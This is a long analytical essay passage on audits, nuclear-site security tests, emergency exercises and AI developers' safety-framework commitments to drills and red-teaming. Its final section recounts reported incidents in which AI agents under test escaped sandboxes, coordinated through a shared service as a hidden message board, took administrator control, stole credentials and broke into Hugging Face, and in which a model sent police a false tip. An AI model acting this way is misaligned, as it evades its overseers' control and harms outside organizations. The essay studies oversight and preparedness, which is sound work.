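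Some parts of this would be hard to transfer to AI. Duflo and colleagues note that assignments may have to last longer than a year in complicated fields, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. AI is surely such a field. Paying auditors for accuracy is a bigger problem, because it requires a correct answer to check their results against. Competent attackers testing the same filter may get very different results, whereas technicians measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. If a second team breaks through and the first did not, the first may have been careless, biased or just unlucky. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could also encourage everyone to try the same familiar attacks. It would be better to pay for each verified weakness and require a full record of failed attempts.

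None of the four studies tested what happens when an organization chooses its own questions, but some of their findings are relevant. The hospitals seem to have improved beyond what was on the inspectors' checklist. In the nursing homes, the changes included staffing levels and vaccination rates, both of which inspectors examine. Pollution near the air monitors fell on scheduled days only where the reading could lead to a penalty. Organizations often put their effort into whatever affects the result, and a company that writes its own questions knows exactly what that will be.

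An examiner could reduce this advantage by choosing tasks from a long list on the day and adding a few that are not on it. For the pathogen filter, the team might expect to produce the report on the 500 test requests. The examiner could then give the team 50 new requests, some in other languages and some split into harmless-looking parts, and ask the team to run them through the filter while everyone watches.

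## Nuclear security tests at Y-12 and research on emergency exercises

An examiner learns little from new questions if the team has already seen them. The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores enriched uranium for US nuclear weapons. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy (DOE), but contractors operate and guard it. Guards there saw details of a simulated attack before a test in 2003, and guard staff received a written test in advance in 2012. A month before the 2012 test, three peace activists reached the building that holds highly enriched uranium, so Y-12 is one of the few places where outsiders can compare tests and official ratings with a real intrusion.

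### A simulated attack in 2003

In a typical live test at Y-12, guards defend the site against people playing attackers. In 2003 each test cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site simulated most attacks on a computer and staged only a few, partly to check the simulations.

On 26 June 2003, Y-12 staged four attacks to gather realistic data for its security plan. Simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious, started an inquiry and asked the department's Inspector General for help.

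According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before they took part in the test. Both denied that this affected what they did. But anyone who had seen the simulations could recognize each attack from certain early events, even though the order of the attacks was secret. The Inspector General called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

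The four wins did not prove a leak, because the simulations might have underrated the guards. Suppose the manager had thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance of a leak, a 20 percent chance that the simulations were much too pessimistic, and a 70 percent chance of neither. Suppose also that the guards would win both of the difficult battles 81 percent of the time with a leak, 64 percent of the time if the simulations were too pessimistic, and 4 percent of the time otherwise. The overall probability of winning both would be

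0.10 × 0.81 + 0.20 × 0.64 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.237.

The leak contributes 0.081 of this total, so the two wins would raise its probability from 10 percent to about 34 percent (0.081 ÷ 0.237). These invented figures would justify an inquiry but not an accusation. Without a prediction to compare with the result, the manager would have had no grounds for suspicion and would have seen four wins out of four as good news.

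The investigators also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said managers had been leaking test details since the mid-1980s, including before reviews by headquarters. Others said managers replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones or kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. The investigators found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them.

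Two employees of Wackenhut, the guard contractor, denied leaking anything. They said that training and the tests both concentrated on the site's most vulnerable areas, so a guard could mistake good preparation for a leak. This may explain some of the accounts, but it does not explain the extra guards, and a Wackenhut official had acknowledged that they were used in past tests. The company had since introduced a useful safeguard. It recorded where guards were at a given moment and started the exercise with those people in those positions.

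Records of ordinary training were also unreliable. In 2005 the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that some guards had signed attendance sheets for refresher training they had not received. Wackenhut replied that hours of training were a poor measure of quality and that meeting the department's minimum qualifications mattered more. The point about hours is reasonable, but the attendance sheets were still false.

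Y-12 needed the test to learn whether it could stop those attacks. The 2003 leak gave the guards a win they hadn't earned, which could have led planners to leave two real weaknesses uncorrected.

### High ratings before the 2012 intrusion

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, the three activists cut through three fences at Y-12 and defaced the uranium storage building. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. One of the activists was an 82-year-old nun. *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2013) records a hearing at which a congressman thanked her for exposing the site's problems.

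Senior NNSA officials had considered Y-12 one of the best-performing sites in the weapons complex, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). Since at least 2010, official reports had indicated that its security systems were working as intended. The contractors assessed themselves, the federal site office based its quarterly reports on those assessments, and NNSA used those reports to give the contractors high ratings. The apparent agreement among the three organizations therefore depended largely on the contractors' self-assessments.

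Meanwhile, broken equipment was waiting for repair, including a camera that covered the area of the intrusion and had been out of service for about six months. Contractor and federal officials received a list of degraded equipment every day. Staff could have produced that list immediately in a document-retrieval drill, even though nobody had worked out how the faults might combine to weaken security.

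Federal officials said they could not, under NNSA's oversight system, make the contractor carry out repairs as long as it had identified the faults and put temporary measures in place. One official reported being told not to evaluate "how" the contractors did their work. Equipment tests were also too narrow. Staff checked that a device was sending a signal but not that all its features worked, and they did not know how long one important feature had not been working.

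An independent review in May 2012 had found that the systems in place were very likely to detect an intruder. The Inspector General did not dispute this but pointed out that the review covered only the alarms. Several alarms went off during the intrusion, but nobody sent an officer promptly. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside, and guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive told investigators that he had not noticed the activists until they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

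A senior NNSA security official suggested that false alarms and too many temporary measures had made the guards complacent. If only one alarm in 1,000 is real, a guard who ignores them all will be right 99.9 percent of the time but will miss the intruder. An announced exercise would probably not expose this complacency, because guards who expect an attack take the first alarm seriously. People may try as hard in a real emergency as in an exercise, but only once they recognize that the emergency is real.

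Contractor officials gave explanations other than complacency. They blamed tight budgets and said maintenance workers had been busy installing new security equipment while repairs to the old equipment piled up.

Like Y-12, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had received misleading marks. At the same hearing, the subcommittee's chairman said that in 2008 the laboratory gave its own physical security a passing mark and the federal managers on site agreed. When another DOE office tested the laboratory independently, it gave the lowest possible rating for both guard performance and the physical protection of classified material.

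### The written test in the patrol car

After the intrusion, the department's Office of Health, Safety and Security began a full inspection of Y-12 on 27 August 2012. Two nights later, an inspector found a copy of a written test in the vehicle of the guard official escorting him. A sample of the guards was due to take the test the next day. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that the test and its answers had gone to many captains, lieutenants and officers. The inspectors suspended testing and rewrote the test.

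The leak began when the inspectors emailed the questions to NNSA's local office and to B&W, the company that operated Y-12, to check them for accuracy. The federal security official at the NNSA office did not think it was his role to comment. B&W forwarded the test to a manager at the guard company, now called WSI, who sent it to two officers. One of the officers told a meeting of supervisors about some revised "job knowledge questions" and emailed the questions to the shift captains to help them prepare their guards.

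WSI's staff all testified that nobody had meant to cheat. The Inspector General had no direct evidence to the contrary but doubted them, partly because the document was clearly labelled as a test. The officer's email also warned the captains not to leave the questions "lying around" or let a guard be found with them during an audit. The officer said he had meant only that the information was for guards.

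The guards would have done nothing wrong by studying these questions for practice. But as with KPMG's stolen inspection lists, anyone who knew the sample in advance could do well on it without being good at the rest of the job.

NNSA blamed a contractor official for misusing material he had received in confidence. The Inspector General thought the underlying problem was that federal officials were too little involved and knew too little about security to check the test themselves. The inspectors therefore had to rely on the company they were testing. The Inspector General had raised a similar concern in a 2004 report about Wackenhut, which helped plan the simulated attacks that its own guards then faced. NNSA had accepted that report's recommendations.

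B&W took over responsibility for the guards after the intrusion and soon decided to end WSI's contract, according to Oak Ridge Today's *B&W Y-12 will terminate WSI Oak Ridge security contract* (2012). B&W offered the unionized guards jobs at the same pay, so many of them probably stayed. Changing the guards' employer did not by itself determine who would write and check the next test.

### Plans for disasters that nobody can manage

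Guarding a building is difficult, but people know how to do it. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knows how to control. He called these plans "fantasy documents", which reassure the public by promising more than any organization can deliver.

Clarke recalls in the University of Chicago Press's *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response* that he had the idea while studying the response to the 1989 Exxon tanker spill in Alaska. The oil industry claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons in two months. In one set of figures, for 4,000 barrels of oil, skimming equipment would collect 1,000 barrels at sea, workers would recover another 1,500 from the shore, and only 100 would disperse naturally.

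The planners were therefore promising to recover 62.5 percent of the oil, but Clarke writes that no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered even 20 percent. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them to a huge spill at sea. Regulators approved the plans without requiring realistic tests of the equipment.

An annual exercise could have made the oil companies faster at calling out crews and launching boats without testing the recovery rate. This would be means–ends decoupling, because staff would carry out a plan that could not achieve its purpose. An AI developer's plan to recover stolen model weights might have the same weakness, since the thief can keep a copy.

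In a review of Clarke's book, Guillén (2001) explains that such plans emerge from conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups. Clarke does not think they are simply tricks by powerful companies. Managers make an unfamiliar disaster seem manageable by comparing it to a familiar one. For example, an electricity company that often repairs storm damage may use its storm plans as a model for a reactor accident.

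Guillén complains that Clarke is inconsistent about whether fantasy documents are dangerous. Clarke sometimes suggests that they hardly affect daily work, but later argues that they make organizations less vigilant and less likely to learn. Guillén suspects that the second view is right. The Inspector General's impression of unjustified confidence at Y-12 fits that view, although the confidence came from ratings rather than a disaster plan. Clarke also accepts that realistic planning has reduced the harm from some disasters, so an outsider who knows only that a plan exists cannot tell whether it is realistic or a fantasy document.

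### What emergency exercises improve

The first argument for exercises is that they can find faults. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between testing equipment and exercising a plan. A test uses measurements to find out whether a system works, for example by cutting its power. An exercise simulates an emergency to find out whether the plan is workable and people know their roles. In a tabletop exercise, participants only discuss what they would do, while in a functional exercise they carry out their duties in a simulated setting.

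This distinction would have been useful at Y-12, where staff needed both to test the equipment fully and to practise responding to its alarms. Grance and colleagues recommend repeating tests and exercises periodically and after changes to the organization or the plan. Their guide covers computer emergencies at single organizations and is advice rather than evidence that exercises work.

Most of the evidence comes from health care. In *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies and found that exercises improved participants' knowledge of procedures, confidence, and understanding of their own and others' roles. Organizations most often benefited by finding gaps in their plans and sharing lessons. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on daily work or on the response to a real emergency.

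Studies of the most elaborate exercises also rarely measure performance in real incidents. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) covers 20 studies of exercises in which several organizations sent out staff and equipment. Fifteen measured what people or response systems had learned, and seven asked participants for their reactions. Only one examined how responders performed and what happened to patients in a real incident, a school shooting in Colorado six months after the exercise. Eleven of the 20 studies did not mention a debriefing, where participants can discuss what went wrong.

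The lack of evidence is understandable, because disasters are rare and no two are alike, and it does not show that exercises fail. But without that evidence, an organization cannot substitute participants' confidence for a record of good responses.

### Two exercises before the Manchester Arena bombing

A terrorist attack in England gave researchers an unusual chance to study a real response soon after emergency exercises. In March 2017, health workers in Manchester held two exercises based on a new plan for distributing large numbers of casualties among hospitals. The first, Elsa, was a tabletop exercise, and the other, Socrates, ran in real time with 187 simulated casualties from a fictional attack on the airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

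*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 86 health workers who responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise felt significantly better prepared by their training than the other 50 did. But the two groups rated their own performance similarly, and about nine in ten in each group said their main role had been clear.

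Interviews with 21 of the Manchester responders suggest why the groups differed so little. Socrates had given managers enough confidence in the new plan to use it on the night of the bombing. Staff had also fixed problems with blood supplies that the exercise revealed, and people who had practised helped colleagues who had not. Because these improvements helped everyone, comparing participants with non-participants would miss much of their value.

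The type of exercise also seems to have mattered. Of the people who answered a question about Socrates, 86 percent said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38 percent for Elsa. The Elsa figure represents only five of 13 people, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, so this is weak evidence that real-time exercises are better.

Skryabina and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call it strong and objective. Respondents chose to take part and judged their own performance months later, and the researchers did not compare patients' outcomes. The most convincing evidence is the specific changes people described, such as the improved blood supply, because they connect a fault found in the exercise with something staff did differently in the emergency. But the exercise and the emergency were only two months apart and involved similar numbers of casualties, and one participant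 doubted that the training would have worked as well after six months.

### When an exercise teaches and when it only certifies

The Manchester exercises were useful because they exposed problems that staff then fixed, and a low score would not have made them less useful. But if the result has to satisfy a customer or regulator, managers have a reason to avoid finding faults.

Money can strengthen that reason, because NNSA pays the company that runs Y-12 partly through an award fee that depends on its performance ratings. B&W lost $12.2 million of its fee for 2012 because of the intrusion, Oak Ridge Today reported. The loss included a $10 million deduction and the entire fee linked to security. If those two items make up the whole loss, the security fee was about $2.2 million, or less than 4 percent of the $60.9 million available.

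Suppose a company could earn $2.2 million by passing one security test, and a leak would raise its chance of passing from 50 to 95 percent. The leak would be worth about $1 million on average. If the company had a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed about $20 million to make cheating unprofitable. The odds are invented, and no investigator established that money motivated the leaks at Y-12, but the example shows why even a modest reward can be risky when cheating is hard to detect.

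Removing all rewards might lead a company to neglect security to save money. Rewarding companies for finding and fixing faults would be safer than rewarding high scores, but a reward for every fault could encourage them to report trivial ones, so a regulator would have to check that the repairs mattered.

Keeping exercises for learning separate from exercises for accountability would also help. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies and found advice to choose one main aim, because the aim affects the scenario, the facilitators' role and the method of evaluation. Most of the exercises they reviewed still had several aims. Few were for accountability, so most of the evidence for the benefits of exercises comes from those meant to train people or improve plans. It would be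 a mistake to use that evidence to defend an exercise run mainly to obtain a certificate.

In an exercise meant for learning, participants can see the scenario in advance, stop to ask questions and try again. The organizer should judge the exercise by what staff fix afterwards. An exercise meant for accountability needs standard measures so that outsiders can compare results. It also needs examiners who know enough to write the test without help from the people taking it. The examiners should keep the scenario secret, test whoever is on duty and record a prediction beforehand.

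Ratings still affect pay at Y-12. The site's current contractor received an overall rating of "Excellent" and 92 percent of its award fee for fiscal year 2025, according to NNSA's *Y-12 FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026). NNSA used information from its own offices and from the contractor assurance system. In 2012, federal officials said this same oversight system had kept them from intervening. The rating may be deserved, but to judge its value as evidence of security, an outsider would need to know how much of it came from tests that the contractor had neither designed nor seen in advance.

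## Emergency exercises in AI developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised in writing to practise for emergencies. OpenAI has since given its drills a lower priority, and Anthropic's current list of governance commitments does not include exercises. Neither company appears to have published the results of a drill. The public evidence is therefore mainly policy documents, which show what each company promised and how the promise changed, but not what its staff practised.

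### Yearly drills at OpenAI

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). The company committed to rating each model's risk in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to releasing only models rated "medium" or lower with their safeguards in place. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, would weigh the evidence and advise OpenAI's leaders.

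The group would also call for safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. OpenAI wanted the drills to build "muscle memory", so that people would have a default response ready in a fast-moving emergency. It also wanted to test that response against "the pressures of our business or our culture".

Commercial pressure may be the hardest part of an AI emergency. Suppose a researcher discovers on a Friday evening that a model already on sale will explain how to make a pathogen if the user asks in a certain way. Withdrawing the model would cut off paying customers, and a competitor plans to launch its own on Monday. Everyone involved may agree in principle that safety comes first, but a drill requires the actual executives to make the decision under a time limit. It may reveal that nobody below the chief executive is willing to switch the model off, or that the chief executive can't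 be reached.

OpenAI's policy only recommended one drill a year, and the company's leaders had the final say on drills unless the board overruled them. This meant that the people whose decisions a drill would test could decline to hold it. OpenAI did not promise to involve outsiders or publish the results. It changed the policy after 16 months and does not appear to have published an account of any drill from that period.

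### Red-teaming as a replacement

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025. The tenth entry in its change log begins "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI explains there that it is moving to "a more durable approach", in which it continuously red-teams its safeguards (attacks them as a real opponent would, to find weaknesses) and assesses how well they work. The rest of the document does not mention drills, though OpenAI may have continued to hold some at a lower priority.

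A good argument for the change is that red-teaming the pathogen filter tests control directly, while a drill in which executives discuss a fictional failure doesn't show whether the filter works. A yearly drill also covers only one scenario on one day, when everyone is probably paying more attention than usual. OpenAI was releasing models more often than before, and red-teamers can attack each new one.

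In the same version, OpenAI also improved how it tests safeguards. It had previously repeated its tests of dangerous abilities on the protected model, a method it now called "flawed". Under the new rules, staff choose a measure for each safeguard and set a level it must reach. An appendix gives examples, such as how much effort red-teamers need to break through, how quickly engineers fix a new jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards), and how well human reviewers have met their response times in the past. The last two measure people as well as software, and the record of past response times comes from ordinary working days. OpenAI does not commit to using any of these measures.

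None of the examples covers how the company's leaders respond to bad news. A red team can report that the filter fails, but someone else must decide whether to withdraw the model and accept the lost revenue. At Y-12 in 2012, several alarms went off as intended, but nobody sent an officer promptly.

A small calculation shows how the two kinds of test fit together. Let *b* be the probability that attackers get past a safeguard in a serious way during a year, and *l* the probability that, if they do, the company responds too late to prevent great harm. The probability of great harm is

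*b* × *l*.

If *b* is 10 percent and *l* is 50 percent, the risk is 5 percent. Cutting *b* to 2 percent through red-teaming lowers the risk to 1 percent, as does cutting *l* to 10 percent through drills. Doing both lowers it to 0.2 percent. Drills therefore remove four percentage points of risk on their own, but only 0.8 after successful red-teaming. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a point in OpenAI's favour, which is that drills add less once red-teaming is very good.

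However, *l* may change when *b* falls. A good red team finds the familiar attacks first, so the rest are likely to be unfamiliar, and staff will probably be slower to recognize and handle them. Better red-teaming could therefore make each remaining emergency harder to manage.

OpenAI did not explain why it could not do both. A drill takes some of the executives' time once a year, which is a small demand on a company of OpenAI's size. The 2025 framework also keeps a fast track for the Safety Advisory Group to handle urgent reports, in which the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI expects to need the fast track only rarely, so without drills the people involved will have little practice using it.

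### OpenAI's incident response plan

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and summarizes OpenAI's framework under the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks.

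The new document describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee's warning, a customer's support ticket, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the right teams. Response teams investigate the cause and contain the harm, and the company decides whether it must report the incident to the authorities. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents.

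OpenAI does not commit in this document to exercising either plan. It commits to checking its security controls through red-teaming, attempted break-ins and outside audits, but not to practicing how the organization would respond. After a real incident, it "may" hold a retrospective "if needed". It also promises to assess the whole framework at least once a year, which could include a practice run but does not have to.

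Several steps of the plan depend on judgement that staff could usefully practise. An organizer might add a fictional customer's complaint that an agent "kept working after I told it to stop" to a normal day's support tickets. Customer support staff would have to recognize that what looks like a billing complaint could be a loss of control. If they only apologize and issue a refund, the rest of the plan will not start.

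Incident reports have fixed deadlines that a drill can use, unlike document requests. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which compares AI companies' safety practices, developers that sign the Code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role in it and the root cause.

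A team that rehearses such a report may discover that it cannot reconstruct the chain of events in two days, perhaps because a customer holds half the logs. That is useful to learn, but a team can report an incident promptly without having stopped the harm. An organizer should record the time taken to contain the incident separately from the time taken to report it, because a company that looks only at reporting time is measuring its readiness for the regulator.

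### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic made a more specific promise than OpenAI. In version 2.2 of its safety framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed to developing procedures for emergencies and to running exercises to make sure it was ready. It named three scenarios:

- pausing the training of a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability;
- responding to a security incident that involves model weights;
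- responding to severe jailbreaks or other vulnerabilities in a model already in use, including by restricting access to it.

An appendix also mentioned "compliance drills" among the basic security measures for all of Anthropic's models, without defining them.

Under the policy, if a model needed stronger protections than Anthropic could provide immediately, the company could block some of its answers or switch users to a weaker model for certain subjects. If that was not enough, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. An exercise could establish whether engineers can do these things quickly and who has the authority to order them. Pausing training would be particularly useful to practise, because the company would lose money and time while the danger is still hypothetical. But Anthropic did not say how often it would hold exercises or who would judge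 them, and it did not promise to publish the results.

The governance commitments in later versions leave out this promise and include no exercises or procedures for emergencies. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in April, has seven commitments on matters such as internal reports of rule-breaking and changes to the policy. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, adds regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults.

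Anthropic probably removed the promise in version 3.0, a "comprehensive rewrite" according to the change log, which took effect in February 2026. Its announcement said the rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The change log covers every version from 1.0 to 3.4 but never mentions exercises, and its entry for version 3.0 links to the announcement for a summary of the changes. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in the log, but someone who read only the log would not learn that the commitment to exercises was gone.

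The policy may omit the old pause exercise partly because Anthropic has since replaced the rule that the exercise rehearsed. Anthropic had committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that one company pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model.

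This explanation does not fit the other two scenarios, because thieves may still try to steal weights and users still look for jailbreaks. Practicing a pause may even be more useful under the new policy, because executives would have to judge how close their competitors were before deciding, with incomplete information and a strong interest in one answer.

Anthropic may also have moved the exercises to another document or to unpublished procedures. It has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which it says covers how it responds to safety incidents. Its announcement of that framework does not mention exercises, but the announcement is only a short summary. Teams may well have continued to practise all three scenarios, since a company can hold exercises without publicly promising to.

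The separation between the two documents affects who can enforce such a promise. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their transparency commitments as competition grew. But SB 53 binds Anthropic to its compliance framework, and the company describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so it can probably remove a promise from that policy without breaking the law. Once the policy stops requiring exercises, an outside reviewer who checks whether Anthropic follows its own procedures will also have no exercises to check.

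### What developers report about their exercises

The closest thing to a published drill result comes from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had held at least one full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months. It also said it had successfully tested rolling back to an earlier version of a model and restricting a model's abilities, and that it could complete a rollback worldwide within 12 hours. Its emergency plan has a named commander and a 24-hour, seven-day duty roster.

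Z.ai's answer does not include the scenario, the date, who took part or what went wrong. The 12-hour figure is the most useful part, because an inspector could ask Z.ai to demonstrate it. Twelve hours might be fast enough for a model that has started giving poor medical advice, but an AI agent breaking into other companies' computers could do a great deal of damage in that time.

The way the institute collected these answers also limits their value. Companies filled in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) themselves and could skip any of its 34 questions, most of which were multiple choice. A panel of experts considered the answers when grading each company's safety efforts. Z.ai's statements closely resemble survey options, so the public may know about its drill only because the company selected one of those options. A company that hopes for a good grade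 has a reason to select it, although that does not make the answer false.

OpenAI answered in its own words, and the part that the institute quotes describes response plans, on-call staff and the ability to withdraw a model update worldwide, but does not mention a drill. The company had used that ability within the previous year, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. The withdrawal is better evidence than a drill that these arrangements work, because staff had to use them on a real product. But leaders might find it much harder to withdraw a popular model because of a danger that its users could not see, so the withdrawal is weaker evidence of how the company would decide under pressure.

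A developer could publish more about its emergency exercises without helping attackers. It could give the general type of scenario, say who chose the date, and report how long staff took to recognize the problem, reach a decision and carry it out. Unrepaired weaknesses would have to stay confidential for a while, but it could say how many it had found and later how many it had fixed.

### Scores for the written promises

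NVIDIA, which makes most of its money from AI chips but also develops models, mentions regular safety drills in its framework. "Regular" does not commit the company to a specific interval, and the mention is not evidence that NVIDIA holds the drills or finds anything through them.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve safety frameworks in December 2025. It compared each framework with detailed criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organize responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 percent to about 35 percent, with a median of 18 percent. SaferAI warned that it was scoring the documents and not the companies' practice, which limits what anyone can learn from the scores.

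The low scores are still informative, because a company that has thought carefully about which risks it will accept and who can stop a release should be able to write this down. Most of the twelve frameworks contained little of what SaferAI was looking for. But the scores cannot rank companies by how well they would handle an emergency, since they depend on what each company writes. A company could gain credit for a sentence about yearly drills without holding any, and would gain none for monthly drills it never wrote about. Bromley and colleagues likewise found that whether the nonprofits they studied had a strategic plan was a poor guide to whether they used it.

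Under SB 53, a developer that includes yearly drills in its official framework and then skips one has broken a commitment that the state can enforce. If the developer describes its incident plan only in general terms, a violation is much harder to prove. Cautious lawyers will therefore tend to prefer vague wording, and a framework could become less informative even while the company's practice stays the same or improves.

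This cannot be the direct reason for OpenAI's change, because the company gave drills a lower priority five months before the governor signed SB 53. Anthropic's rewrite came after the law took effect, but there is no evidence that the law prompted the company to drop the promise of exercises. Legislators could reduce the temptation by requiring every large developer to hold exercises at set intervals, since a company would then gain nothing by leaving them out of its framework.

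### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

People can disagree about what even a detailed framework requires. In early 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as having reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing it without a safeguard that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguard only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

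The disagreement concerns a table in the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which lists the protections OpenAI requires for models that reach the High threshold in cybersecurity. One entry calls for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own, before OpenAI uses such a model on a large scale internally. These safeguards might include a second AI that monitors the model's actions, or a rule that a person must approve them. The entry does not make this requirement conditional on the model acting independently for long periods.

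That condition appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk that a model with High cyber abilities "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy might get around OpenAI's own monitoring. OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because the safeguard matters most for a model that can do this. But the critics' reading fits the wording of the requirement better, because the requirement itself is stated without the condition.

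Neither a document-retrieval drill nor red-teaming would have exposed this problem. Staff could have produced the framework in seconds, and red-teamers could have tested every safeguard the company had decided to install. A proof drill might have helped after the release by showing who chose the narrower reading, when and why. An interpretation that someone wrote down and approved before the release deserves more trust than one that first appears in reply to a critic.

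A tabletop exercise could have revealed the ambiguity earlier. The organizer would describe a fictional model that has reached the High threshold for cybersecurity but whose tests of long-range autonomy are inconclusive. Each person with a say in the release would then independently list the safeguards the framework requires. If the lists differed, the company could correct the wording before a finished model was waiting for release, when the same people would have a commercial reason to prefer the looser reading.

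## The 2026 AI agent break-ins as unplanned tests of readiness

OpenAI and Anthropic faced real emergencies in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records and, between 30 July and 9 September, disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. In October it disclosed that another Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Nobody at either company chose when these events would happen or knew in advance what they would involve, so they are better evidence of everyday readiness than an announced drill. Most of the dates below come from the companies themselves.

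| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When contained | Affected parties told | Authorities told | Records used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and shut down the last copy of the model family on 29 July | 20 July | Unknown | Agent transcripts and both companies' system logs |
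| First three Claude break-ins | Earliest in April | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic stopped such tests on 23 July | 27 July; one organization not yet reached on 30 July | Unknown | Test transcripts |
| Fourth Claude break-in | Unknown | Anthropic, by 9 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Test transcripts |
| False tip to police | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | The police system marked it as spam, date unknown | Unknown, after 28 September | The police were the affected party | Test logs |

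### Two alerts before the attack on Hugging Face

In August, OpenAI published a detailed chronology in a technical report. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. Its agents were supposed to work separately, each in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and many were supposed to have no internet access. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a shared software service as a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

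On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the shared service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

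Both alerts were correct. The failure came afterwards, when people had to decide how serious the activity was and whom to tell. Responders had seen the message board in June, but the leaders in charge of the July response did not know it existed or understand what it meant. The organizer of an emergency exercise could have checked this step by sending on-call staff an alert like the one of 27 June and seeing whether they stopped the test.

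*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and that OpenAI did not know at the time. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took credentials for OpenAI's internal systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and told Hugging Face. By OpenAI's dates, Hugging Face was told nine days after the break-in began, although Tom's Hardware says ten.

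OpenAI (2026) published the first public account quickly, on 21 July. It said that previously unknown software flaws let the agents out, but did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which were earlier chances to stop them. The August report, published five weeks later, included those alerts.

### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

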